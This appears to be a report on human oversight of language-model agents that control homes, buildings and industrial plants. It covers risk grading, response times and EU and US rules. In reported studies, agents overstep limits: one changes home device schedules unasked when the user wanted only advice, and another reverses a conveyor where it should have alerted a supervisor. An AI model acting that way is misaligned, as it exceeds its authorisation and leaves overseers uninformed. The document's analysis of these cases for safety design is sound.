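# Human Oversight of Language-Model Agents That Control Homes, Buildings and Industrial Plants

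## What the agents do and where a person can stand

A large language model is a program that learns from text to produce text. It becomes an agent when it runs repeatedly with software tools that read sensors and send commands, each time reading information, choosing an action and carrying it out. Such agents now switch lights and adjust thermostats in homes. Researchers have also let them set air-conditioning temperatures in an office and move workpieces along a laboratory production line. Human oversight here means whatever people do to keep an agent within bounds, from setting limits beforehand to reading its log afterward. How much oversight an agent needs depends mainly on what it can control and how quickly a mistake would do damage.

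The agents work in a loop of sensing, deciding, acting and checking. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) describes a home energy agent built around this loop. A perception module collects meter readings and device states. A "brain" module contains the language model, its instructions, its memory and a description of the house. An action module sends commands to appliances and answers to the resident, and the next round of readings shows what changed.

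*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, uses the same cycle for factory equipment but puts a digital twin between the model and the machinery. The twin is a software copy of the machinery's state, plus a catalogue of functions that other programs can call. It turns a flipped bit in a controller into a line of text about a workpiece arriving at a holder, and turns the model's reply back into a machine command. The model works only from that text, so if the twin is out of date, the model can reason sensibly from a description that no longer matches the plant.

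### One cycle in a house, a cold store and a chemical plant

Three cases run through everything that follows. All the figures in them are illustrative.

The house has a heat pump, an electric car, lights and a lock on the front door. At half past three the resident writes to the agent that she will be home at six and wants the house warm without paying the evening tariff. The agent reads the hall temperature (17 °C), the state of the heat pump and the price table, which lists a higher electricity price from five. It decides to heat early and sends the thermostat a setpoint of 21 °C. A setpoint is the target value that an automatic controller works to maintain, so the thermostat now controls the heating to reach 21 °C. Half an hour later the agent reads the hall temperature again. If it has not changed, there is a fault that the thermostat's acknowledgement did not show, such as an open window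 or a tripped breaker.

The refrigerated warehouse holds frozen fish at −22 °C, and the agent shifts its electricity use to cheaper hours. The agent reads air temperatures, door openings, compressor load and the day's prices. It then lowers the setpoint to −25 °C at noon so that the fish stay cold enough through the evening, when electricity is expensive, with the compressors mostly idle. Checking takes longer here than in the house because a pallet of fish takes hours to respond, while the air takes minutes. A good air reading at one o'clock therefore gives little information about the fish.

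The chemical plant runs a stirred reactor whose reaction gives off heat, which is removed by cooling water flowing through a jacket around the vessel. The agent reads the reactor temperature, the position of the cooling valve and the laboratory's analysis of the last batch. It raises the temperature setpoint from 80 °C to 82 °C to get more product out of the feed. Suppose that ten minutes later the reactor is at 82 °C, but the cooling valve has gone from 60% open to 95%. An agent that checks only the temperature will conclude that the action succeeded and miss that the reactor has almost no spare cooling capacity for the next disturbance.

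### The layers beneath the agent

In homes, buildings and industrial plants, the agent sits on top of conventional control equipment. Actuators, the devices that change the physical world on command, form the bottom layer. Regulatory control sits above them and consists of the fast loops that hold temperatures, pressures and levels at their setpoints. Interlocks operate alongside these loops, using fixed logic to block an action or shut equipment down when a limit is crossed. In the slower supervisory layer above, people or software choose setpoints and operating modes. Industrial engineers draw a similar stack as a pyramid, with planning and enterprise management at the top.

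| Layer | House | Refrigerated warehouse | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory layer | Comfort temperature, charging hours | Air-temperature setpoint, defrost times | Reactor temperature and feed-rate setpoints |
| Regulatory control | Thermostat | Compressor and expansion-valve controllers | Temperature, pressure and flow loops |
| Interlocks | Heat pump's pressure cut-out | Compressor cut-outs, refrigerant-leak shutdown | Feed cut-off at high reactor temperature |
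| Actuators | Heat pump, door lock, car charger | Compressors, fans, defrost heaters | Feed pump, cooling-water valve |

Language models mostly work in the supervisory layer, in large part because they are too slow for the fastest control loops. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. One system for controlling chillers needed about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to switch chillers on and off over a span of minutes but far too slow for loops that cycle in under a second. According to the review, conventional optimisation is also more direct and easier to verify when the inputs are clean numbers and the objective is fixed. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a survey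 from the perspective of control theory, likewise treat the models as an addition to control engineering rather than a replacement for it, and say that high-level reasoning has to align with the low-level controllers.

Some commands, however, have no regulatory loop beneath them. A command to unlock a door goes straight to the bolt. Xia's agents also send commands to individual devices, such as running a conveyor in reverse. The designer therefore has to work out the agent's place in the stack for each action. A bad reactor setpoint has to get past a temperature controller and an interlock before it causes harm, but nothing checks a bad unlock command unless someone adds a safeguard such as a validator, a separate program that accepts or rejects each proposed action.

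### How this differs from a thermostat

A thermostat compares one measurement with one target. A home-automation rule links a specific trigger to a specific response, such as keeping the kitchen light on when the dishwasher is on. An engineer can list in advance everything either of them will do. Xia calls such a system an automaton, and reserves the term "autonomous system" for one that interprets open, partly unpredictable input and works towards an objective as it runs.

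The logs from He and Jazizadeh's agent show the benefit of that openness. A user asked for a good light level for reading in the living room. The agent looked up the lamp, found its brightness at 50 and set it to 75, although nobody had written a rule connecting reading with 75.

The same logs also show a drawback, which is that the agent sometimes took actions users had not requested. One user asked it to turn off the television when nobody was in the room, in a house that had no television. The agent scheduled changes to the lights and the air conditioning instead, which He and Jazizadeh count as adaptability. Another user asked it to recommend an energy-saving schedule, and the agent presented one and then changed the devices' schedules without being asked. He and Jazizadeh remark that some users would like the convenience and others would prefer more control. For oversight design, the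 second reaction seems right, because the user had asked only for advice.

An agent's behaviour is also less repeatable than a thermostat's. A thermostat that passes a test today will behave the same way tomorrow, but Neubauer and colleagues cite a building-optimisation system whose recommendations varied from run to run. They also point out that providers can update hosted models without notice.

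### Six positions for a person

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, sort human feedback by when it arrives: at initial setup, during the task or after it. For physical equipment the middle phase needs splitting up, because approving a valve movement and watching one happen are different jobs. A person can stand in any of these places:

- Setting goals and limits beforehand. The warehouse manager fixes the range within which the agent may move the air setpoint, and goes home.
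- Approving a plan. The resident reads tomorrow's heating and charging schedule and accepts it as a whole.
- Approving an action. The plant operator sees a proposal to raise the reactor to 82 °C, and nothing moves until she confirms it.
- Watching with a stop button. The agent changes the setpoint itself while the operator follows the trend on a screen and can halt or reverse the change.
- Reviewing afterwards. The warehouse manager reads the night's log at seven in the morning.
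- Taking over in an emergency. The operator disconnects the agent and closes the feed by hand.

The agent's design determines which of these are available. In the earlier of Xia's two production-line systems, a manager agent writes a plan and operator agents turn each step into device commands, so a person could read the whole plan before anything moves. In the later system, the agents base each command on the latest events on the line. This lets them react to changes as they happen, but there is no plan to read in advance, so a person can only approve single actions or watch a screen.

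Three standard terms describe where a person stands. *Human in the loop* means that an action waits until a person approves it, either on its own or as part of a plan. *Human on the loop* means that the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. *Unsupervised operation* means that no person approves or watches actions as they happen. An unsupervised agent can still have preset limits, a morning review and an engineer on call, but nobody is there to catch a bad command before it takes effect.

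Plan approval does not fit neatly into these terms. A resident who accepts a schedule at breakfast is in the loop for that decision, but by mid-afternoon she is at work, the weather has changed, and the agent is still following the schedule.

One installation can also mix arrangements, with the lights unsupervised and the lock waiting for approval. Neubauer and colleagues build the stakes into their own scale, which has four levels:

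1. The model advises and a person decides.
2. The model produces something that a person reviews before use.
3. The model acts alone in low-risk matters such as comfort settings.
4. The model acts alone, without human oversight, where safety is at stake, as in emergency ventilation.

They placed four of their 66 studies at level 3 and none at level 4.

### What runs in late 2026

Homes are the furthest along, with Gemini for Home, Google's replacement for Google Assistant, already a consumer product. Oberoi (2026) reported in September, in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, that users could now combine a media command with another kind of command in one request. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google had finished rolling out faster responses to common smart-home commands by late November. A resident who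 asks for the lights to go off is usually there to see whether they do, which is a weak form of human-on-the-loop oversight that disappears when an automation runs in an empty house.

He and Jazizadeh's prototype is more informative about measured accuracy. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a month of recorded electricity data from each of four real houses in Texas and New York, along with simulated appliances. To avoid inventing appliances, the agent was meant to fetch the device list and then query the device's current state before executing a command. These steps helped. When a user asked for a kettle that the simulation listed as offline, the agent suggested checking the network settings. The researchers put 120 requests to the agent for each house, 480 in all, and graded every answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

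| Type of request | Average grade | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 98% | 13 s |
| Memory of preferences | 97% | 12 s |
| Device status and control | 86% | 19 s |
| Energy analysis | 77% | 27 s |
| Scheduling and automation | 74% | 14 s |
| Cost questions | 49% | 49 s (34 s without two outliers) |

These averages include partial credit, so they overstate how often the agent got everything right. Of the 80 cost questions, it answered 21 correctly, 37 partly and 22 wrongly, so its 49% score reflects only 26% fully correct answers. The 86% score for devices could likewise mean anything from 72% to 86% fully correct, and two of the five kinds of device request asked only for a reading. However, some of the scheduling errors came from the simulated interface, which returned incomplete data. Current models would very likely score higher, so 86% is a poor guide to today's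 error rate. Partial credit would still be a problem, because a partly correct valve command may do harm where a partly correct lamp setting would not.

Agents have been tried in larger buildings, but there is no published record of routine use. The review by Neubauer and colleagues, which covers peer-reviewed work up to March 2026, found four pilot-level papers describing three field deployments, and found no sustained operation. Twelve of its 15 papers on control tested their systems only in simulation. The main exception is a trial by Sawada and colleagues in a real office, where a model received overhead heat maps, sensor data and occupants' comments. It issued temperature setpoints over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, and energy use fell by 47.9%. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a later study of language-model climate control, reports that the trial also cut comfort dissatisfaction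 by 26.3% compared with the baseline.

That result comes from one office over less than a season, and a saving of this size depends heavily on how well the building ran before. In a simulation calibrated to a real plant, a chiller system beat an expert baseline by only 1.9%. The review calls the office trial human-in-the-loop, but an occupant who comments on the temperature is giving the model information, not approving its next setpoint.

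The documented industrial example is Xia's laboratory production line in Stuttgart. In a first test, the agents turned 50 plain-language tasks into production plans, and 88% of the plans ran and achieved their task. A second test compared the agents' commands with reference answers in 100 situations. GPT-4o gave the right command in 81% of them. It was right in all of the routine situations and in 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts or failed sensors. All 19 wrong commands therefore came in exceptions, and the percentages imply that there were about 32 of these. In one recorded failure, a conveyor would not move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The model instead ordered the conveyor to run in reverse, to clear a possible jam, so a supervisor relying on the agent for alerts would not have received one.

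GPT-4o scored 100% in both groups after further training on recorded pairs of events and commands. Xia warns that such training changes a model's behaviour on every input, and recommends it only where engineers can characterise the inputs in advance. Exceptions are the hardest inputs to characterise in advance, so the perfect score probably applies mainly to exceptions that resemble the recorded ones. People monitored the production-line experiments throughout, and Xia did not test the agents unsupervised in safety-critical settings. Companies may already be running similar agents in live plants without publishing the results, and experiments on a laboratory line can't show whether they are.

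## Listing the agent's actions and the rules that restrict them

A designer has to choose oversight separately for each action, so the first step is to list everything the agent can do, which is usually much more than anyone wants it to do. The home agent in He and Jazizadeh's paper could change schedules without being asked because it had a scheduling tool. A list based on the agent's intended job would have missed that action.

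*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) follows ISO 31000 in dividing risk assessment into three steps: identifying what could happen, measuring likelihood and impact where possible, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The paper leaves severity out of its analysis because it depends so heavily on the deployment. For an agent that controls locks and valves, severity is the largest part of the assessment, and only someone who knows the site can judge it.

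### From tools to actions

The list of actions starts with the agent's tools. If the system has a function catalogue, like the one in Xia's digital twin, the catalogue can serve as a first draft. Suppose an agent in a house with 40 devices has three tools: one switches any device on or off, one writes automation rules and one sends messages. The first tool alone allows 80 commands, and the second lets the agent set any of them to run at any future time.

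The next step is to trace what each command reaches. The software may show "kitchen plug 2", and only someone who looks behind the counter will find that it feeds the refrigerator. Several kinds of indirect action are easy to miss:

- Cutting a supply. Switching off the router also disconnects the leak sensor that reports through it.
- Writing or deleting a rule that acts later. If the agent deletes the rule that starts the heating below 8 °C, nothing happens until winter.
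- Changing what people see. The agent might raise an alarm limit, mute a notification or rename a sensor.
- Acting through a person. A message telling a contractor that a pipe is empty can do as much damage as opening a valve.
- Leaving something undone. Every temporary change needs a second command to end it, and the agent may fail before sending it.

The list needs separate entries for combinations of actions. Starting the heat pump, the car charger and the oven together may trip the main breaker and stop the freezer, although each command is harmless alone. The commands may come from different agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

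The list stays manageable if the designer groups commands that have the same worst possible effect. Twenty lamps can share one row, with a separate row for the light over the stairs.

### Grading each action

The grade depends mostly on how bad the worst plausible harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how long the time to harm is (the time from the first detectable sign of a problem until damage or injury), and whether anyone would notice the failure. Reversing a command may not undo the harm it caused. For example, the agent can relock a door in a second, but that does not bring back a laptop stolen while the door was unlocked.

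One workable rule is to grade an action low if the harm would be discomfort, minor illness or a small bill; medium if it would be serious loss of property; and high if it would be injury or death. The grade goes up by one if the harm is lasting and nobody is likely to notice in time to prevent it. All the entries below are illustrative.

| Action | Worst plausible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time to harm | Would anyone notice? | Grade |
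|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House: switch off the heating for six hours on a mild day | Discomfort | Yes | Hours | Yes, the resident feels it | Low |
| House: switch off the plug that feeds the refrigerator | Spoiled food, minor illness | Power yes, food no | About 4 hours | Often not | Medium |
| House: unlock the front door while nobody is home | Burglary | Lock yes, theft no | Minutes | No | High |
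| House: delete the frost-protection rule | Burst pipes | Rule yes, pipes no | Hours, once a frost begins | No | High |
| Warehouse: lower the air setpoint from −22 °C to −25 °C | Higher electricity bill | Yes, apart from the power already used | Hours | Yes, in the compressor load | Low |
| Warehouse: raise the air setpoint to −12 °C | Loss of the fish | Setpoint yes, fish no | About a day | Yes, through the air-temperature alarm | Medium |
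| Warehouse: raise that alarm's limit from −18 °C to −5 °C | Loss of the fish after a second fault | Limit yes, fish no | About a day after the second fault | No | High |
| Plant: cut the reactor's feed rate by 5% | Lost production | Yes | Hours | Yes | Low |
| Plant: raise the reactor setpoint from 80 °C to 82 °C | Runaway reaction, injuries | Only while spare cooling remains | Minutes | Only if someone watches the cooling valve | High |
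| Plant: bypass the high-temperature feed cut-off | Runaway reaction, injuries | Bypass yes, injuries no | Minutes after the next disturbance | Only if the bypass triggers an alarm | High |

An action's rating can depend on other rows. Raising the warehouse setpoint to −12 °C is rated medium only because the alarm would go off. If the agent can also change the alarm limit, the setpoint change is rated high too.

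Switching off the refrigerator is worse than it looks, because people may eat unsafe food without knowing it. If the agent turns the plug off at ten in the morning and on again at four, the food is cold by dinner and nothing shows that it was warm for hours.

By design, the rule leaves out how likely the agent is to make each mistake. The wrong commands in Xia's second test all came in exceptions, so an average error rate is a poor guide to how reliable the agent is when exceptions occur. It is safer to assume that the agent will eventually give the wrong command and to grade the consequences. This makes the rule somewhat too cautious about actions that the agent almost never gets wrong.

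Engineers often grade failures by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. This method can rank a nuisance above a possibly fatal action. With scores from 1 to 4, a possibly fatal action that is rare and easy to detect gets 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, while a moderate nuisance gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Grading actions by severity first avoids this problem.

The rule also ignores interlocks, so a two-degree change to the reactor is graded high. A plant designer may object that almost everything would then be graded high. Grading ranges of values separately addresses this. If engineers have shown that the reactor keeps ample cooling anywhere between 78 °C and 80.5 °C, changes within that range can have a lower grade.

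### When circumstances change the grade

Switching off the heating for six hours is low risk on a mild day if a healthy resident is home to feel the cold and turn it back on. The same command is high risk on a −10 °C night when the house is empty, because a pipe in the loft may freeze and cause serious property damage with nobody there to notice.

It is also high when the resident is frail, even without a frost. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines recommend at least 18 °C indoors in cold seasons, and a higher minimum for vulnerable people. An 85-year-old may not feel how cold the room has become, or may be unable to get up and change the thermostat. The low rating depended on a resident who would notice and react, so it no longer applies.

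So the heating needs several rows, and the software has to select one before each command. Outdoor temperature comes from a weather service, and if that reading is missing, the software should apply the worse grade. No sensor measures the occupants' frailty, so someone has to enter it and keep it up to date, including when a grandmother comes to stay for a week or a resident returns from hospital. Someone also has to record when the refrigerator contains insulin, because that raises the grade of its plug from medium to high.

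The more dangerous choice sometimes depends on the situation. Unlocking the front door of an empty house is high-risk, but during a fire, keeping it locked would cause the harm.

### What CISA and its partners advise

After grading the actions on the list, the designer can mark those that outside rules restrict. The most direct official advice on language models in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world.

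The agencies place AI on the Purdue model, a standard ranking of industrial systems from equipment at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI that the agencies give |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for improving workflows, analysis of plant data |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
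| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early detection of equipment faults |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies or balancing loads |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None running there, but a source of training data |

The agencies write that language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and does not forbid their use at lower levels. Still, an agent that writes a reactor setpoint works at level 2 or 3, below the levels where the agencies expect language models to be used.

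The guidance advises readers to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This is weaker than a prohibition, and the guidance sets no threshold. NSA's press release on the guidance (2025) describes the advice more narrowly, as including a human in the loop for critical decisions.

The agencies are firmer about safety. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". By safety they mean physical safety, but they do not define a safety decision. The term could cover only decisions about when to trip an interlock or shut equipment down, or it could also cover any setpoint change that brings equipment closer to a trip. The broader reading seems better for design, because the two extra degrees in the reactor use up the same cooling capacity whether the agent labels the change as safety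 or production. Under that reading, designers would treat every high-graded action at an industrial site as a safety decision.

Several reasons stand behind this advice:

- Models may not be reliable enough for critical decisions, and they sometimes invent plausible but false data.
- They may respond too slowly for control work, and with active control a problem can escalate before operators know about it.
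- Their decisions are hard to explain or audit afterwards.
- Their accuracy can drift as the process changes.
- Attackers can manipulate them, for example through prompt injection, in which text planted in the input works as an instruction.

CISA and its partners support these reasons more with argument than with measurement. Xia's results for exceptions are consistent with the first reason, but a simulation result, discussed in the later section on machine limits, challenges the agencies' overall caution. The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI lose manual skills and awareness of the plant. This loss makes operators less effective as the human in the loop that the agencies recommend, so an approval step alone does not address their concerns.

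They also prefer network designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An agent that changes setpoints needs a way to send commands into the plant, so a company that followed all of their advice would probably end up with a model that reads exported data and makes recommendations, which an operator enters by hand.

The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. It addresses owners of critical infrastructure, so the designer can mark the reactor setpoint and the feed cut-off as "advice". Its definition of OT also includes building management systems and physical access controls, so the warehouse setpoint and its alarm deserve the same mark even if no authority regards the warehouse as critical. The guidance is not intended for households.

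### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 is its rule on human oversight, and it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges the provider, which is the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

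1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret that output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
5. intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The fifth ability takes some thought in a plant, because a stop button that only disconnects the agent leaves the reactor at the last setpoint it received, which may be wrong.

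Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It comes close only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance without their active involvement), where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, an operator who watches a screen and can stop the agent may be enough. Unsupervised operation is harder to defend. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could argue that preset limits and a morning review are proportionate for a slow process, but the Act requires oversight while the system is in use, which weakens that argument.

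Most of the agents described so far are probably not high-risk under the Act. One way a system can fall into that class is through its use in critical infrastructure, which *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald draws three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines, all of which a system must meet. It must be a safety component, it must help to run infrastructure on the list, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity.

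The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow this further. Under them, "heating" includes district heating and district cooling, so a heat pump in a private house does not count. Demand response, in which customers shift their electricity use to help the grid, does count as part of electricity supply. The warehouse is still not covered, because its agent shifts load to save money, which is not a safety function. Its owner would also have to be a designated electricity entity. Annex III's list of infrastructure does not include food storage or chemical production, so it omits the most dangerous of the three cases.

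The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classed as high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are less clear. A system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but a very similar system that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not. A designer whose system is near that boundary should not count on the operator to keep it out of the high-risk class.

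The second route to high-risk classification is through regulated products, such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. An agent that raises reactor temperature to increase output doesn't have a safety purpose, but a component without one still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The Commission's example is software that times the closing of lift doors.

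The reactor agent's status therefore depends on whether a bad setpoint could hurt someone. Its provider would say it couldn't, because the interlock would act first. That seems fair only if engineers designed the interlock to handle the worst setpoint the agent can send. It is also unclear whether an agent that the owner adds years later is a component of the pressure vessel. A company should get advice on that question before relying on either answer.

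None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Safety components of regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must ensure that theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Regulators will have to decide whether an unannounced update to a hosted model, which puts a new model behind an unchanged interface, is a significant design change.

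### Machinery and process safety

The Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent ones to the EU Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, Article 14 does not apply to the warehouse compressors.

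The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has requirements for control systems that change their own behaviour or work with some autonomy. Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard.

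These duties fall on the manufacturer, but under the regulation, any company that substantially modifies a machine, including its owner, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The modification may be digital. Roughly, a modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it adds a hazard or raises a risk, and it calls for new protective measures. Adding an agent that only moves the warehouse setpoint within the compressor maker's published range would probably not be a substantial modification, but adding one that can override the compressor's cut-outs might well be.

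For the chemical plant, the more important document is IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. These systems are the sensors, logic and valves that make up interlocks such as the reactor's feed cut-off. A company assigns each interlock a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, based on how much it depends on that interlock. A level 2 interlock must have less than a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed. The standard also calls for interlocks to be separate enough from ordinary control that a fault in one does not disable the other, and it requires formal procedures for bypassing or modifying them.

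That scheme allows an agent to choose setpoints from the layer above regulatory control, but the agent should have no means of writing to the interlock, its limits or its bypass. The 2010 edition of a companion standard on safety software, IEC 61508-3, advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. That advice was written with older kinds of AI in mind, but a language model is harder to verify than most of those.

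An agent without access to the interlock can still make accidents more likely by making the interlock act more often. The expected accident rate is roughly the number of times per year that the interlock has to act, multiplied by the chance that it fails when it does. Suppose the reactor reaches its trip temperature once in ten years and the interlock fails one time in 200. That gives 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years. If the agent runs the reactor closer to the limit, so that it reaches the trip temperature twice a year, the rate becomes 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, or one in 100 years, even though the interlock is as reliable as before. Engineers therefore need to repeat the hazard analysis before the agent starts work, and to count how often the interlock has to act afterwards.

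The US workplace-safety regulator OSHA recognises IEC 61511 as good engineering practice under its binding rule for hazardous chemical processes, although the standard itself is not a law. In the EU, the Seveso III directive requires operators of major-hazard sites to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and operators commonly show that they have done so by following the standard. The bypass of the feed cut-off therefore gets the strongest mark in the table, and the simplest design leaves that command out of the agent's tools.

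### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. If the case is too technical for them to prove this, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. It can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to keep complete logs of what the agent read, proposed and did.

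A resident whose pipes burst because the agent deleted the frost rule could claim under the directive for the damage to the house, and an injured plant operator could claim for the injury. The warehouse owner could not use the directive to recover the value of the fish, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. That claim would depend on the contract with the supplier or on ordinary negligence law, so the owner should agree with the supplier on who is liable for such losses before signing. A company that develops an agent for its own plant can also count as a manufacturer.

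Human approval does not necessarily shift liability to the person who approved the action. A manufacturer remains liable to the injured person even when someone else's mistake contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. It can also be hard to reconstruct who was responsible, especially when no person takes part in the decision.

### What remains unregulated at home

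In an ordinary home, no rule described here requires a person to approve what an agent does, watch it or be able to stop it. Article 2(10) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. This exempts the resident but not the company that sells the agent, which has Article 14 duties only if the system is high-risk. The European Commission does not regard comfort, convenience and automation as safety functions in themselves. A gas boiler's flame supervision could be a safety component, but a request for 21 °C in the hall normally would not be.

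The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that a system which opens a home to registered residents by face, voice or fingerprint is outside the high-risk class for remote biometric identification, because residents knowingly present themselves at the entrance. Unlocking the door on a text command involves no biometrics. This action is rated high in the table, but nothing in the Act requires a second check before the door unlocks.

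General product law still applies. Manufacturers must sell electrically safe appliances, and the lock and the heat pump must each meet the rules for their product type. Those rules mostly cover the device as sold, but the danger from an agent often comes from a permitted command given at the wrong time. For example, an agent could switch off the heat pump while the house is freezing, and the heat pump would still be working correctly.

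The people at risk may not have chosen the agent. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the Act's explanatory text, acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its user. For example, a daughter who installs a heating agent in her father's flat is a private user, so the Act gives her no duty to check on him, and the supplier may not know that he is frail. Unless the supplier asks about frailty during setup and holds back risky commands by default, the daughter has to decide how much oversight the heating needs.

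## Working out whether a person can answer in time

Asking a person to approve an action doesn't protect anyone if the answer arrives after the damage. So for each action on the list, the designer has to compare the time to harm with the total time the agent, the person and the equipment need.

The comparison matters most when the proposed action is a remedy, such as closing a valve, because the problem gets worse during the wait. If nobody answers an optional proposal, such as raising the reactor to 82 °C, the plant loses only a little output. The danger with an optional change is that the operator approves it and the reactor's state then shifts before the agent carries it out.

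### Adding up the delays

Human approval of a remedy can work only if

detection + model response + notification + human answer + physical effect < time to harm

- Detection runs from the first detectable sign of the problem until the software registers it. An agent that reads a sensor every ten minutes may be ten minutes late before it has done anything wrong.
- Model response is the time the language model takes to read the data and write a proposal.
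- Notification is the time the message takes to reach the person's phone or screen.
- Human answer covers noticing the message, understanding it, deciding and replying.
- Physical effect runs from the command until the equipment has stopped the problem from getting worse.

Process engineers already apply a similar test to alarms. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, defines an alarm function to include the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) adds up the detection, decision and response times. If the total exceeds the time allowed, he does not count the operator as a layer of protection.

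The right-hand side of the test, the time available, also has to be estimated. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) divide the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate at which the reading is changing. They then check the result in a simulation, because the rate is seldom constant. Assuming a constant rate can give too short or too long an estimate, depending on the equipment. A cold room usually warms more slowly as it approaches the outside temperature, so an estimate based on its early warming rate errs on the side of caution. A runaway reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so the same calculation overestimates the time the operator will have.

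### A warm room and a leaking pipe

Suppose the refrigerated warehouse also has a chilled room for vaccines, which must not get warmer than 8 °C. The room's compressor fails while the air is at 2 °C, and the air warms by 0.1 °C a minute. It will reach the limit in 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 minutes. The agent proposes to start a backup unit, which would take power from the frozen-fish store, so the manager on call has to approve this.

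In the house, a pipe under the kitchen sink leaks 10 litres a minute, and the floor can take 50 litres before it is damaged, which leaves five minutes to stop the leak. All the figures are illustrative.

| Delay | Chilled room | Leaking pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 min | 30 s |
| Model response | 1 min | 15 s |
| Notification | 1 min | 15 s |
| Human answer | 25 min | At most 3 min 45 s |
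| Physical effect | 8 min | 15 s |
| Total | 40 min | 5 min |
| Time to harm | 60 min | 5 min |

The chilled room warms slowly enough for the manager to answer in time. If she answers in 25 minutes, the air stops warming at about 6 °C. The vaccines would be at risk only if she took more than 45 minutes.

The resident would have to notice the message, understand it and reply in under four minutes, and the design should not rely on that. The valve must close first, and the system must tell the resident afterwards. If a leak sensor triggers the valve directly, without waiting for the model, the water stops after about 45 seconds, with 7.5 litres on the floor. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". The resident can reopen a water valve, however,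 and a false alarm would only interrupt her shower. The designer should still check that the same valve does not feed a fire sprinkler.

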